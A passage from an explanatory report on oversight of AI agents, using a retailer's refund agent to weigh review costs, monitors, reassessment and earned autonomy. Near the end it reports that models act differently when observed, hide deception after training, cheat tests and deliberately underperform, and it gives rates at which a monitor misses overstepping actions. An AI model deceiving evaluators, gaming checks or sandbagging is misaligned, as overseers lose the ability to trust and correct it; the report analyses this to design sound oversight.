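The earlier estimate of one minute per refund may be optimistic. At two minutes each, checking all 1,000 daily refunds would take about 33 hours, which would occupy more than four full-time employees and cost $833 at $25 an hour. The agent's ten daily errors cost only $500, so even perfect reviewers would cost more than they saved. With reviewers who catch 80% of errors, checking every refund is worthwhile only if the average error costs more than about $104.

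The retailer has cheaper options:

| Method | Staff time per day | Staff cost | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | None | $0 | $500 | $500 |
| Approve every refund | 33 hours | $833 | $100 | $933 |
| Audit 50 refunds after payment | 1 hour 40 minutes | $42 | About $500 | $542 |
| Have an automated monitor stop suspicious refunds for a person to check | 25 minutes | $10 | $85 | $95 |

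**Sampling** doesn't prevent errors, because the auditor checks refunds after the money has been paid. It is valuable for detecting a sharp rise in the error rate. At the normal rate of 1%, an auditor who catches 80% of the errors in a daily sample of 50 refunds would find 0.4 a day on average. If the rate jumped to 10%, the auditor would find about four. A retailer that investigated whenever the auditor found at least three would notice the jump on the first day about 77% of the time, and would investigate needlessly on fewer than one normal day in 100. Rare mistakes would still be missed on most days, since one that affected one refund in 10,000 would appear in the sample about every 200 days.

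**Spending limits** reduce losses without using staff time, but they apply equally to correct and wrong refunds. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything above it. The retailer could set a daily maximum for refunds slightly above its forecast. This would limit the loss from a runaway agent but not stop the ordinary $50 errors, and genuine customers might have to wait for refunds after a busy holiday.

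**Automated monitors** can check every action, but they make mistakes. The table uses two error rates from an early version of Anthropic's auto mode. It missed 17% of the actions in which Claude had overstepped, and Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At those rates, a refund monitor would stop about eight of the ten daily errors and four correct refunds. The table assumes that an employee then judges all 12 correctly, and it excludes the cost of running the monitor.

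Those rates come from coding, so the retailer would have to measure its own. A monitor built on the same model as the refund agent might make many of the same mistakes. If the monitor caught only 40% of errors, the remaining losses would be $300 a day, still less than the cost of checking everything. Anthropic still advises human review for high-stakes changes, where a single miss could cost far more than a refund.

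Another option is to isolate the agent in a sandbox, which Anthropic considers safe but laborious because engineers must configure each new capability. Fewer interruptions also have commercial benefits. Anthropic reports that auto mode users in business accounts ship about 25% more code changes, although the teams that adopted it may differ in other ways.

Organisations can also focus human review on the riskiest work. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends quick reviews for routine code and closer reviews for changes to logins, encryption or infrastructure. It adds that researchers still need to find out whether this approach preserves productivity and whether developers bypass it.

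### Changes that reopen the decision

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an ARC tier is a snapshot, and recommend repeating the assessment after any significant change. For the refund agent, such changes might include:

| Change | Example | Why the old tier may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The agent can issue gift cards | Fraudsters can resell them, and the cap on card refunds doesn't apply |
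| Wider permission | The refund cap rises from $200 to $2,000 | Each successful fraud can cost ten times as much |
| New model | The vendor replaces the model | Earlier test results may no longer hold |
| Added agent | A marketing agent starts reading refund notes | Customers' data can leave by a new route |
| New users | A tool for staff opens to the public | Strangers can now try to manipulate it |
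| Incident | Auditors find a cluster of wrong refunds | The assumed error rate was too low |

IMDA suggests matching the review to the change. A refined prompt might need only a light review, while a new model or more autonomy would need a full one. Light reviews of prompt changes carry some risk, though, because in Vaid's experiments one sentence about how the software accepted code made agents far more likely to cheat. Rerunning the agent's tests after every change to its instructions would be a sensible minimum.

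A new model can reopen many decisions at once. The World Economic Forum points out that a company's agents often share a model, so one flaw can affect all of them. Its strict rule for added agents is that an agent acting on another's request may use only the permissions that both hold. Under this rule, the refund agent in version 4 could pay a customer at the coordinating agent's request only if the retailer had explicitly authorised the coordinating agent to order payments. The retailer would therefore have to record this indirect access.

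Gradual changes are easier to miss. The Responsible AI Institute describes organisations that relax approvals, connect new software and raise limits one reasonable step at a time, until the agent barely resembles the cautious pilot they assessed. Suppose the retailer lets its agent pay refunds up to $20 without approval, then raises the limit by half five times, to $152. A rule that required a new assessment whenever a single change doubled the limit would never have applied. If the retailer compared each new limit with the last one it had assessed, the second increase, to $45, would trigger a review.

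The Institute argues that changes in capability, rather than a set schedule, should trigger reassessment. But this works only if someone notices the change. A vendor may update a model without announcing it, or an employee may switch on automatic approval. A scheduled review may find changes that nobody reported. Stanford requires both scheduled and change-triggered reviews for high-tier systems, and Zeltser gives every grant of autonomy an expiry date.

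### Earning less oversight

Reassessment can also reduce oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, is expanding its use of coding agents in stages. It began in October 2025 with its own employees, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. During that phase, it built central logging and a list of approved connections. It is now extending access to other agencies, with contractors to follow.

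The World Economic Forum advises setting "promotion gates", which specify the evidence an agent needs before it gets more authority. Deciding this in advance makes it harder for a manager to lower the standard later. Agents should also be able to lose autonomy. In Zeltser's example, a security team might withdraw that autonomy if the phishing agent removed two legitimate messages in a quarter.

The length of the error-free record an agent needs depends on the failure being ruled out. If an agent handles n independent cases without an error, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is roughly 3/n. About 1,500 faultless refunds, which the retailer handles in two days, would support an error rate below 0.2%. At 0.2%, errors in unreviewed refunds would cost no more than errors in reviewed ones do now. Ruling out a disaster that happens more than once in 100,000 cases would take 300,000 faultless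 refunds, or 300 days, and the vendor might well replace the model before then.

The record also includes only the errors that reviewers catch. If they catch 14% of the agent's ten daily errors, the log will show between one and two a day. The retailer might then stop requiring approval because the agent looks reliable, when the reviewers are inattentive. Before promoting the agent, the retailer should have someone other than those reviewers audit a sample of the approved refunds.

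### Autonomy certificates

An outside body could also decide how much autonomy an agent may have. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest of their five levels at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The process would work as follows:

1. The developer gives the certifying body a private working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level.
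2. The certifying body, which could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company, runs its own tests.
3. If the tests support the case, it issues the certificate. If not, the developer revises the agent or the case.
4. The developer renews the certificate when the agent's specifications or environment change, with a faster process for minor updates.

Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent. To measure the level, Feng and colleagues also suggest that testers set a pass mark and have the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If it passes, it is at L5. If it fails, a person gives more help each round, starting with approvals and then advice, until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level.

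This test might not distinguish caution from incompetence. An agent working alone might fail because it stops and waits for a person, or because it carries on and makes mistakes. Only the first kind of failure shows that the agent's autonomy is limited, so the certifying body would need to examine what the agent did as well as its score.

A certificate would also provide little information about how much harm an agent could do, because it grades the agent's autonomy and not the range of actions it can take. A customer could push an agent above its certified level by turning off approvals, unless software enforced the limit. Certificates would be most useful as third-party evidence of autonomy, which is one part of a risk assessment.

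### Does good behaviour under supervision last?

Promotion and certification both depend on the assumption that an agent's past behaviour predicts what it will do with less supervision. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) compares agents to self-driving cars and argues that people can gradually intervene less as an agent proves consistent and predictable, while still overseeing risky or ambiguous situations.

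This is reasonable for ordinary mistakes. Version 3 is probably as likely to misread a clause about opened packaging whether or not an employee will check the refund. If the tools, customers and model stay the same, thousands of properly audited cases are good evidence about the next thousand.

The case is weaker if the agent's behaviour depends on whether it is being watched. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) argues that good behaviour under observation is weak evidence of a model's values, because leading models act differently when they believe they are being observed. It also cites experiments in which safety training failed to remove deceptive behaviour, and one kind of training taught models to hide it better. Researchers had deliberately trained those models to deceive, so the experiments show that deceptive behaviour can persist but don't show that a typical refund agent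 has it. Still, the World Economic Forum tells organisations to allow for deception during evaluation, including deliberate underperformance.

An agent can also do worse without supervision for reasons other than deception. Its record under supervision may partly reflect corrections by employees. Fraudsters may try harder once they discover nobody checks the payments.

The retailer can test some of this directly by randomly letting some low-value refunds through without approval, giving the agent no sign of which ones, and auditing both groups equally carefully. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 audited refunds in each group (for an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level). At two minutes each, the audits would cost about $3,800. The test would measure the effect of removing corrections, but not whether the agent would behave differently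 if it could tell which refunds skip approval. It also wouldn't reveal very rare failures or how fraudsters will respond, so the retailer should keep its payment caps even if the results are good.

The retailer should also keep the ability to bring supervision back. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that extended use of AI erodes the skills people need to oversee it, and IMDA warns that staff may no longer know how to do the work when an agent fails. If nobody at the retailer has judged a refund for a year, employees who start approving refunds again won't catch as many of the agent's mistakes as they once did. Having employees regularly decide some claims before they see the agent's answer would keep them in practice.
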